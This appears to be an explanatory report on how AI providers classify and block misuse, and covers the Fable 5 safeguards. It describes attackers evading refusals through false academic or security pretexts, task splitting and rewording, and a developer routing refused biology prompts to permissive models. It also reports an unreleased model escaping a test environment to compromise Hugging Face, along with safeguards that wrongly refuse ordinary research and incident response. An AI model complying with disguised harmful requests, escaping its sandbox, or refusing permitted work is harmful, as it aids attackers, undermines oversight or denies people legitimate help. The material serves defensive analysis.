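While developing malware, members of an Iranian state-sponsored group claimed to be working on a final university project or writing a paper or article on cybersecurity. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that they used these pretexts to get around the safety responses they encountered, but does not quantify how much help they received.

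The company said in November 2025 that it had strengthened both its classifiers and the model in response. Attackers continued to use similar pretexts. TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage* summarises Google's report of February 2026, in which the Chinese group APT31 posed as a security researcher. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again described attackers posing as security experts. Their continued use of the pretext does not show that it still works, since trying it takes almost no effort.

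Google points out that the competition requests would have been harmless if a real competitor had made them, which limits what any classifier can do with a user's claim to be in a competition. Suppose one in 1,000 requests for a certain kind of security help is harmful, and 30% of honest users mention a competition. If only 5% of harmful requesters do so, about one in 6,000 of the people who mention a competition has a harmful aim, and the claim is good evidence of innocence. If attackers learn the trick and 90% of them use it, the figure rises to about one in 330. The claim is then slightly suspicious and cannot justify a low-risk label, but blocking everyone who makes it would also be a poor answer, because more than 99% of them are telling the truth.

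Some users leave the purpose unstated and describe the work in more neutral language after a refusal. Anthropic reports three examples:

- The operators of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia met several refusals, including one after Claude had identified a document as material for political defamation. They negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability.
- A Russian-speaking user running a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic asked for a system to score radio staff. Claude flagged its political weighting. The user gave the weighting a neutral name and kept it.
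- A user linked to Chinese security services asked for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, which Claude refused. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for official "control".

In all three cases Claude objected first, so it could recognise the problem. The later wording got past that objection, and a classifier that read only the later wording would have missed the most useful warning. The success rate is unknown because Anthropic does not say how many attempts failed. The same report describes one AI laboratory that tried more than 12,000 requests to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, each using a different technique. Most failed, and the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

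### When the innocent purpose may be real

A stated purpose is hardest to judge in biology, because the same experiment can serve medicine or weapons. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. The application described the work as civilian, but a military research institute would have carried it out.

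The request came through a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers. Its developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse, and later had Claude write much of the code for a version that sent biology prompts to more permissive models. The developer described this to Claude as a remedy for excessive refusals. Many honest developers want such a remedy, so Claude had a plausible reason to help. Claude also helped edit later research documents from the chikungunya project. These documents described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of biological function.

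Another user, working through a reseller, had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The draft took about an hour, and the classifiers allowed it because the application focused on weakening the virus. But knowing which genes help a virus escape the immune system could also help someone preserve or strengthen that ability.

Two further projects, on venoms and toxins, went ahead largely unimpeded, as intended. The classifier was designed to stop novices from making known biological weapons, and these researchers were studying new compounds with possible medical uses. In one project, the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports.

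These cases cannot all be counted as false negatives. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and says that some researchers may not know the final aim of their own programme. When it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Without reliably knowing which projects were harmful, nobody can calculate the classifier's error rate. An operator can still run a narrower test of whether the classifier applies its written rules correctly.

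### Asking for small pieces

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of a harmful task split into smaller requests. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its investigation confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

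The group's operators posed as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Their software also divided each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking login details, and gave these to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the agents did not have the wider malicious context.

Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to intrusion. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic's account does not separate the effect of the false purpose from the effect of splitting the work into tasks, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

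The September 2026 report describes an Iranian user who developed malware and fake login pages through free accounts spread across 16 single-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards performed less consistently when the user broke the work into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. The company gives no refusal rate for those tasks, so the size of the difference is unknown.

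A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It split the work across sessions and hid what product the software was for. The safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and the group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. In a Russian case, a user buying goods with both military and civilian uses said that some sensors were for civilian biomedical work. The user asked for help with price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, each of which looks ordinary on its own.

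This kind of disguise differs from the others because each request, taken alone, may be correctly classed as low-risk. Most people who ask for a login page are building a real one. A stricter classifier would therefore block many honest developers and might still miss the harmful project, because the evidence lies in how the requests fit together. Defences have to connect requests through conversation history or account records.

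### Benchmarks and current models

Most public benchmarks test rewording more thoroughly than realistic false purposes or long projects. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 unsafe instructions written as direct commands, ten in each of 44 categories. It also has 20 variants of each instruction, which add 8,800 prompts. The variants include questions, slang, misspellings, technical terms, persuasion, encoded text and other languages.

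The benchmark counts an answer as compliance if it gives substantial help, even if it begins with a warning or an apology, and as a refusal if it doesn't, even if it begins by agreeing. This definition suits a test of safeguards because it focuses on what the user receives. The team collected more than 7,000 human judgements. A small model trained on them agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as far larger models did.

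Xie and colleagues tested more than 50 models and found that rewording requests substantially changed compliance. Models responded inconsistently to requests that used technical terms, uncommon dialects or languages with little training data. Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 were among the models that refused most, so the results describe systems long since replaced. Each category has only ten base prompts, so a single answer changes its score by ten percentage points.

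Prompts from old benchmarks also spread into training data. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which tested a new way of training refusals, found 37 of SORRY-Bench's 440 base prompts in its training set and reported results on the other 403. Removing exact overlaps helps, but a model may still have learned from close variants of the remaining prompts. *PsychoSafe* also used XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 contrasting unsafe ones, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score on SORRY-Bench.

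A defence can reduce false refusals without making disguised requests more successful, at least on known tests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on refusals that contained both a statement of refusal and a reason with models trained on the reason alone. Training on the reason alone reduced false refusals. The researchers found no consistent rise in harmful compliance across four families of models on four benchmarks that included adversarial wording, one of which was SORRY-Bench.

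The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures how much less safe a system becomes under attack. It grades the system on ordinary hazardous prompts, then applies jailbreaks and grades it again. The difference is called the "Resilience Gap". If a system gave safe answers to 95% of plain prompts and 80% of attacked ones, the gap would be 15 percentage points. All 39 models tested scored lower under attack than on their plain safety rating.

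MLCommons uses public, widely known attacks. Developers may have trained against them, so the gap could be larger for a new disguise. MLCommons also left the systems' names out of its first results, so an operator cannot use those results to choose a model.

Attack success also depends on the number of turns in a conversation. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with longer conversations. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with one prompt and 24.68% over several turns, while for Gemini 3 Pro the rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. For one model, Nova Lite, the rate was almost 35 points lower over several turns. A single-prompt score is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles longer conversations, and adding a fixed amount to the score would not correct it.

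*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, compares four leading models. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against them and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every field tested, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, less than $300 was enough. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

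The best-protected models of mid-2026 resisted a broad set of known attacks that defeated some of their competitors. FAR.AI held back some attacks and does not treat a good result as proof of security, and the June bypass of Fable 5 supports that caution. The leaderboard tests whether the safeguards as a whole can withstand jailbreaks, but none of these benchmarks reports how often a triage classifier mislabels a plain, plausible request for routine work.

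### How companies noticed real cases

Threat reports show that people use these disguises in practice, but the reports include only cases that a company detected and chose to publish. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as notable and novel rather than typical. Except for one case of copying a model's abilities, they involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more heavily protected Fable or Mythos models. This could mean that the newer safeguards worked, that attackers preferred models with weaker safeguards, or that some misuse went unnoticed.

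The way each case came to light affects what sort of misuse the reports can contain.

| Case | What alerted the company or helped it act | Could one request have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Sustained activity, with several operations per second at its peak | Unlikely, since each task looked legitimate |
| Iranian malware developers using Gemini | They pasted in a script containing their server's address and an encryption key | Yes, through their own mistake |
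| Chikungunya grant application | The classifier blocked it, and the link to a military institute raised concern | Yes |
| Central African propaganda operation | Outside investigators sent a tip | The account's identity came from other evidence |
| Russian purchasing operation | Anthropic detected breaches of its usage and regional policies | Unlikely, since the requests looked mundane |

Large operations leave more traces than small ones. Suppose there are 10 large operations and 200 small ones, and a company detects 80% of the large ones and 5% of the small ones. It will find eight large operations and ten small ones. A reader of its report would think the two were about equally common, although small operations are 20 times as common. Well-disguised requests are undercounted for the same reason. Someone who makes a single well-disguised request from an ordinary account in a permitted country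 produces no unusual volume, shares no infrastructure with known attackers and gives outside investigators little to report.

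## Drawing the categories and setting the boundary

Well-disguised requests rarely appear in threat reports, so an operator has to decide what to block without knowing how many of them it misses. A well-documented example is Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 with very broad classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. The company explained how it had drawn the cybersecurity categories, and it moved the boundaries in both areas within two months.

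### Four categories of cybersecurity work

Many cybersecurity skills are dual use, serving both legitimate and harmful ends. A defender who searches a program for flaws does much the same work as an attacker looking for a way in. In July 2026, Anthropic explained that Fable 5's classifiers divide cybersecurity work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Who benefits | Intended treatment |
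|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Attackers far more than defenders | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot | Depends on who is doing the work and who authorised it | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, testing encryption protocols, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Mostly defenders | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
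| Benign | Debugging, patching, log analysis, incident response, reverse-engineering malware | Defenders, with little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

Security teams regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including ways of avoiding detection. Anthropic blocks these techniques anyway because they can do so much harm and turn up so often in real attacks.

High-risk dual use is ordinary work for a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems. Only context separates the tester from a criminal, and a classifier cannot confirm that context. So Fable 5 blocks the category for everyone until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known users.

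Searching for vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could use, is low-risk if other widely available models could find the same flaws and high-risk if they could not. The reasoning is that attackers gain little from a flaw they could find with another model, while defenders gain the chance to fix it. But the category depends on the flaw and not on the request. It may not be clear how hard a program's flaws are to find until the model has looked, so the classifier has to estimate the risk from the target and the kind of search. A search can also change from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a stronger model.

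The scheme excludes some topics, including scams without malware, cheating in games and collecting data from websites. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these and does not consider others harmful. For an operator copying the scheme, "out of scope" is another low-risk label, so it needs its own row in the inventory.

### What a request gains by passing as the next category down

The earlier formula for the value of a low-risk label also works for any two of these categories. If *V* is what a successful request is worth, and the service blocks a share *b*₁ of requests in the category where a request belongs and *b*₂ in the category it passes as, then:

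gain = *V* × (*b*₁ − *b*₂)

The table uses invented block rates of 99% for both prohibited and high-risk requests, 40% for low-risk ones and 3% for benign ones.

| The request belongs in | It passes as | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | High-risk dual use | 0 |
| High-risk dual use | Low-risk dual use | 0.59 *V* |
| Low-risk dual use | Benign | 0.37 *V* |

Disguising a prohibited request as penetration testing doesn't help an attacker, because the service blocks both. The high-risk category, which includes penetration testing, therefore acts as a buffer. Suppose the classifier puts 10% of requests one category too low and 1% two categories too low. About 1.6% of prohibited requests would get through, compared with 7.9% of high-risk ones. If the operator allowed all high-risk work, the figure for prohibited requests would rise to 11.5% with the same classifier. A verified-access programme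 has this effect for the users it admits, so the line between prohibited and high-risk work needs more testing before such a programme opens.

The formula treats *V* as fixed, but the evasion tests on Claude Opus 4 showed that disguising a request can also make the answer less useful.

### How a safety margin works

A safety margin is a band of probably harmless requests that a classifier is deliberately set to block. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. The margin overlaps considerably with low-risk dual use, so the company blocks many requests that it does not find very worrying.

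The margin protects against errors in the classifier's score. In this example, danger is measured from 0 to 100, and harm starts at 70. The classifier's score has normally distributed errors, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. Harmless requests have true scores centred on 30, with a standard deviation of 15. The table shows what happens to harmless requests and to the harmful requests that are hardest to recognise, which have a true score of exactly 70.

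| Block at or above | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed, worded plainly | Missed if a disguise lowers the score by 10 | Missed if it lowers the score by 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (no margin) | 1.3% | 50% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.8% | 16% | 50% | 98% |
| 50 | 13% | 2.3% | 16% | 84% |
| 40 | 29% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 50% |

The first 10 points of margin cut misses on undisguised requests by 34 percentage points and block another 3.5% of harmless requests. Moving the boundary from 50 to 40 cuts misses on undisguised requests by only about two percentage points and blocks another 16% of harmless requests. This last step is easier to justify if people use mild disguises, because it cuts misses on mildly disguised requests from 16% to 2.3%. No margin in the table works well against a disguise that lowers the score by 30 points.

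A margin also makes some bypasses less serious. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets a request into the safety margin or slightly beyond it, narrow harmful if it unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of such behaviours. By the end of June, it considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor.

The classifiers worked well against undisguised requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a test in which the model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an outside partner found the model did not comply with any harmful single requests, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques. The UK AI Security Institute got past the safeguards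 with its own methods during brief testing, but had not reliably completed long attack tasks by the time of release.

### The June 2026 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On the same day, it gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon found that they could prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report.

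On June 12, the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

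Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specifics, but officials told the company they had acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Those safeguards were supposed to keep the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities. If one team had already got past them, officials could reasonably worry about what else people might do with the same method.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. In its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. The company described the work as routine defence that Fable 5 blocked only out of caution.

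This is strong evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It does not establish what the technique could have achieved on harder targets, although Anthropic said the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The two sides were partly judging different things. Anthropic looked at how much harm the answers could do, while the government's stated reason was that someone had bypassed the safeguards at all.

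The order also took a defensive tool away from its users. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, described the shutdown as an example of the dual-use dilemma, in which the same tools help both defenders and attackers. Some observers thought Anthropic had invited the order by stressing how dangerous the underlying model was.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained the new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

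On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence about the next one. An operator would need tests on unfamiliar kinds of task to learn more. CAISI's reported verdict also casts doubt on how much the new classifier added. If the original safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the change may have done more to end the dispute than to reduce danger. Anthropic acknowledged that the change also caused more false alarms in coding and debugging, which it classes as benign.

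### False alarms and the people they affected

According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards were stricter than ideal. How often users encountered them depended heavily on their field. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports two outside evaluations. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

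*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* ran a small test of Fable 5 with the first version of its safeguards, using 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of the questions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
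| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

The test's author thinks the classifier was misfiring because it blocked more questions in school biology than in virology. But each subject had only 15 questions, so a gap of four could easily be chance. Anthropic had also chosen to block almost all biology, so most of these blocks resulted from policy, not a faulty score. The exam questions on computer security asked about concepts, while Anthropic trained its cybersecurity classifiers mainly on long practical tasks. This may explain why the computer security result seems inconsistent with Vals AI's.

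Programmers and security researchers complained too. In June, *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* described researchers whose simple code analysis kept triggering the filters. After the model returned, Antipov (2026) reported in *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* that it was blocking programmers' requests that posed no real threat. We can't estimate an error rate from these complaints, because people whose requests went through had no reason to write about it, but they are consistent with Anthropic's statement about the new classifier.

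*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) argues more broadly that refusals slow down security teams. When a model refuses to help analyse an attack, the analyst has to do the work by hand, and time matters in a live incident. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself, but the change delayed its response. Most organisations could not have switched so quickly.

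Bianco adds that attackers face no such penalty, since they can choose open models with few restrictions. This is a good argument against blocking work that those models already do well, but it is weaker for the hardest tasks, where Fable 5 may still provide help that open models cannot. The complaint also covers two different problems. Anthropic classes incident response and malware analysis as benign, so blocking them is an error that a better classifier could fix. But Anthropic blocks exploit writing on purpose, so a more accurate classifier would block it more consistently.

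Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready. Operators could use the same refusal rates, broken down by profession and type of task. If a service worked for almost everyone but failed nearly every biologist, an average across all users would hide the problem.

### Fallback as a softer penalty

Fallback to another model reduces the harm from a false alarm. Anthropic's apps switched automatically to the latest Opus model and showed the user which model had answered. For developers who connected their own software to Fable 5, the default was a block with a category for the reason, and they had to turn fallback on or build it themselves. The exam test ran through Claude Code and got hard errors, and its author warned that these could stop a larger job that depended on the answer.

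Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, defends the arrangement in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that if Anthropic would not release the model without these classifiers, users would realistically have been using Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. The argument works for someone who rarely triggers the classifiers. A biologist in June gained little from Fable 5 over Opus, but kept access to Opus.

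Suppose an answer from the stronger model is worth 100 to an honest user and an answer from the fallback model is worth 85. A wrongful refusal loses that user 100, while a wrongful fallback loses 15. The operator could therefore set a wider safety margin with fallback, since it could raise more than six times as many false alarms as with refusal and do the same total harm to honest users.

A fallback model also reduces what a harmful requester gains by evading the classifier. If the stronger model's help is worth *V*ₛ and the fallback model's help is worth *V*𝒻, the gain is *V*ₛ − *V*𝒻 instead of *V*ₛ. The requester has less reason to disguise the request, but also gets *V*𝒻 without doing so. The arrangement is safe only if *V*𝒻 is small, either because the fallback model is less capable or because its own safeguards stop the request.

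The choice of fallback model therefore matters a great deal. One of Anthropic's tests asks models to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, so falling back to Opus 4.8 removed most of the ability. The later Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4%, so an operator that always fell back to the latest model would have lost much of that protection through a routine upgrade. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, flagged cybersecurity requests on most of its interfaces still went to Opus 4.8.

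### Moving the boundary back

Anthropic blocked almost all biology at launch because it believed Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user develop a biological weapon. Useful research can involve the same dangerous materials. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. Building a precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer, and people in every other field would have had to wait.

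In August, Anthropic replaced the crude boundary. Its staff rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then used those rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and checked it. As a result, biology-related fallbacks fell by 85%, which mostly benefited clinicians and people asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, noted that dual-use work such as virology and toxicology remained off limits. Requests for such work now went to Opus 5.

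The 85% figure measures only the drop in false alarms. Anthropic said the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no false-negative rate from before or after the change. A drop that large could come from better separation of the two kinds of request, a more lenient boundary, or both.

On the imaginary scale, with a typical error of 10 points, the operator had to block every request scoring 50 or more to miss only 2.3% of the least obvious harmful requests, and so blocked 13% of harmless ones. If better training halved the error to 5 points, the operator could move the boundary to 60 and still miss 2.3%, while blocking about 3% of harmless requests. Moving the boundary to 60 without improving the classifier would raise the share missed to 16%.

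The cybersecurity boundary moved again in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the new model may search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, for any user. It still may not do so in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Defenders normally have their own source code and most outsiders cannot obtain it, so access to the code is harder to fake than a stated purpose. The boundary is still imperfect because anyone can read open-source code, and some people have good reasons to examine compiled programs.

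Anthropic widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, but still expected significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The classifiers flagged essentially every example in the company's test set of harmful cybersecurity requests. That test set can therefore no longer measure improvement, so outside attempts to break the safeguards are more informative. One contractor tried for about 74 hours and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Most of its partial successes came from splitting a task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow individually.

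The trend continued in November. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as before.

### Grading how serious a bypass is

The June dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the company and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score comes from four axes:

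- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. Help that would speed up an expert scores higher than help that only a novice would need.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
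- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted tester kept confidential, scores zero.

Adding the four scores gives a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off safe behaviour across many attack tasks is CJS-4, and getting the model to reproduce a textbook example of a database attack is CJS-0.

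The baseline for capability gain changes over time. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before then, the jailbreak would have been serious because no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour scores zero. By the same reasoning, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would rate at or near CJS-0, going by Anthropic's account of it.

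Reviewers may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous enough by itself, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

In this invented example, a tester privately reports a way to get blocked help from a model. The example assumes that every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and that a total of 3 falls in the low band.

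| Axis | Finding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Saves a novice some time and tells an expert little | 1 |
| Breadth | Works on two related kinds of flaw | 1 |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs a skilled user and many attempts | 1 |
| Discoverability | Took months to find, and the tester kept it confidential | 0 |

The provisional level is CJS-1. The reviewers then notice that one answer identified a previously unknown critical flaw in software that millions of people use, so they can raise the jailbreak to CJS-3. If the total had come out at CJS-3, they could not have lowered it, even if they thought it exaggerated the danger. A later assessment could give a lower score if ordinary tools had caught up by then.

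The one-way rule suits a developer that grades its own product, because it removes the temptation to downplay a bad result. The protection is only partial, since the developer also chooses the axis scores. Adding those scores together creates a different problem. A public, easy and broad technique that helps attackers only slightly could get the same total as a secret one that gives experts a dangerous new ability. Reviewers can raise the second technique's rating but can't lower the first's, so any remaining mistakes will tend to exaggerate the danger. That is safer than understating it, but the June episode shows that overreaction also harms people.

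Measuring gain against what other models can do also creates a collective problem. Each company can justify allowing a task because its competitors' models already perform it, and its own release then becomes part of the baseline for everyone else. A government that used the scale would need to track the baseline as well as individual scores.

### Rules for choosing a boundary

A simple calculation helps to set the boundary. Let *q* be the probability that a request is harmful, *D* the damage from allowing a harmful one and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when *q* × *D* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *C*, which means when:

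*q* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

If *D* is 1,000 times *C*, the operator should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Fallback lowers *C*, which brings the threshold down to about 0.015% with the values used earlier. *D* should include only the damage that the answer adds beyond what the requester could do with help from elsewhere. If other tools offer so much of the same help that *D* is only 10 times *C*, the threshold rises to about 9%, and most of a wide safety margin is no longer justified. Nobody knows *D* precisely for a catastrophe, but writing down an estimate lets other people challenge it.

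Several practical rules follow from Fable 5's first six months:

1. Define each category by the work requested and by what it adds to existing tools, and list examples. A stated purpose should not be enough to move a request across a line where the treatment changes.
2. Change the treatment at the point where the classifier makes the fewest mistakes, even if two categories then get the same treatment.
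3. Set the margin separately for each subject. Biology and cybersecurity differ in how much damage a miss can do and in how well a classifier can separate good requests from bad ones.
4. Launching with a crude, broad boundary is reasonable if the alternative is a long delay, but someone should be responsible for narrowing it. That person should report the false-negative rate alongside any fall in false alarms.
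5. Grade a newly reported bypass before moving the boundary in response. Then try the proposed fix on the harmless work most similar to it, which in June was coding and debugging.
6. Name a specific fallback model, and test a replacement's abilities in each restricted subject before switching.
7. Check the boundary again whenever a stronger model becomes widely available, since a block that once kept a rare ability from attackers may now only inconvenience defenders.

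## Deciding what the classifier may read

A category boundary works only if the classifier can tell which side a request falls on, and that depends on what the classifier reads. The person or agent under review should not write the evidence for their own label. A chat service can follow this principle only partly, because the requester writes the request. An AI agent produces both the commands it runs and text about them. The commands are much better evidence because they determine what happens, while the agent can easily add a reassuring explanation to any of them.

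Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, follows this principle. Its classifier decides whether to block an agent's action before the action runs. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve, misjudge how much an action will affect, follow instructions that someone planted in material it reads (prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own.

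A user with harmful aims is not on the list. Auto mode protects users from their own agent and treats the user's word as the source of permission. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much unneeded access agent defences leave open, reports that when the researchers put the instruction to make a call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they tried. An operator worried about malicious users also needs other safeguards.

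### Which actions reach the classifier

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run immediately. So do actions that match an allow-rule written by the user.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, connections to outside tools and file operations elsewhere on the computer.

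An allow-rule is a risk label that the user writes in advance. A rule that permits one test command gives the agent little freedom, but a rule that permits any command starting with the name of a programming language lets the agent run whatever it writes in that language. In June 2026, Anthropic found that about 5% of active command-line users allowed every shell command and another 43% had language rules that were nearly as broad.

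Many people wrote these rules to avoid constant prompts, not because they had judged the commands safe. If the rules stayed active, the classifier would never see the commands most able to cause damage. Auto mode therefore suspends the rules until the user switches to another mode. Anthropic calls its list of suspended rules a best effort, since no such list can be complete.

Narrow rules stay in force, which leaves a smaller gap. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a narrow rule can still allow a destructive option that its author did not anticipate. One setting closes the gap by suspending every shell allow-rule, but the commands those rules would have allowed must then wait for the classifier.

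### What the classifier reads

The table combines the original design with Anthropic's later documentation.

| Text | Who produces it | Does the classifier read it? |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | The user | Yes |
| Commands and other tool calls | The agent, which cannot change them without changing what happens | Yes, apart from read-only lookups |
| Explanations and reasoning | The agent | No |
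| Tool results, such as files and web pages | Potentially anyone | No |
| CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the agent | Usually the project's developers | Yes |
| Check for unsaved changes to the code | Claude Code itself | Yes, before a command that could discard them |

The classifier does not read the agent's explanations, because they could lead it to make a bad decision. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved an action, or that a file was certainly its own. The agent need not be lying, since an overeager agent may believe its own argument, which could make the argument more persuasive.

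Attackers plant instructions in tool results. The classifier rarely needs those results, because a dangerous action usually looks wrong whatever prompted it. If a web page tells the agent to send passwords to an unknown address, the attempt to send them is enough to justify a block. The agent still has to read the page, so a separate probe scans tool results and adds a warning to suspicious ones. To succeed, an attack must get past the probe, redirect the agent, and produce an action that the classifier allows without access to the planted text.

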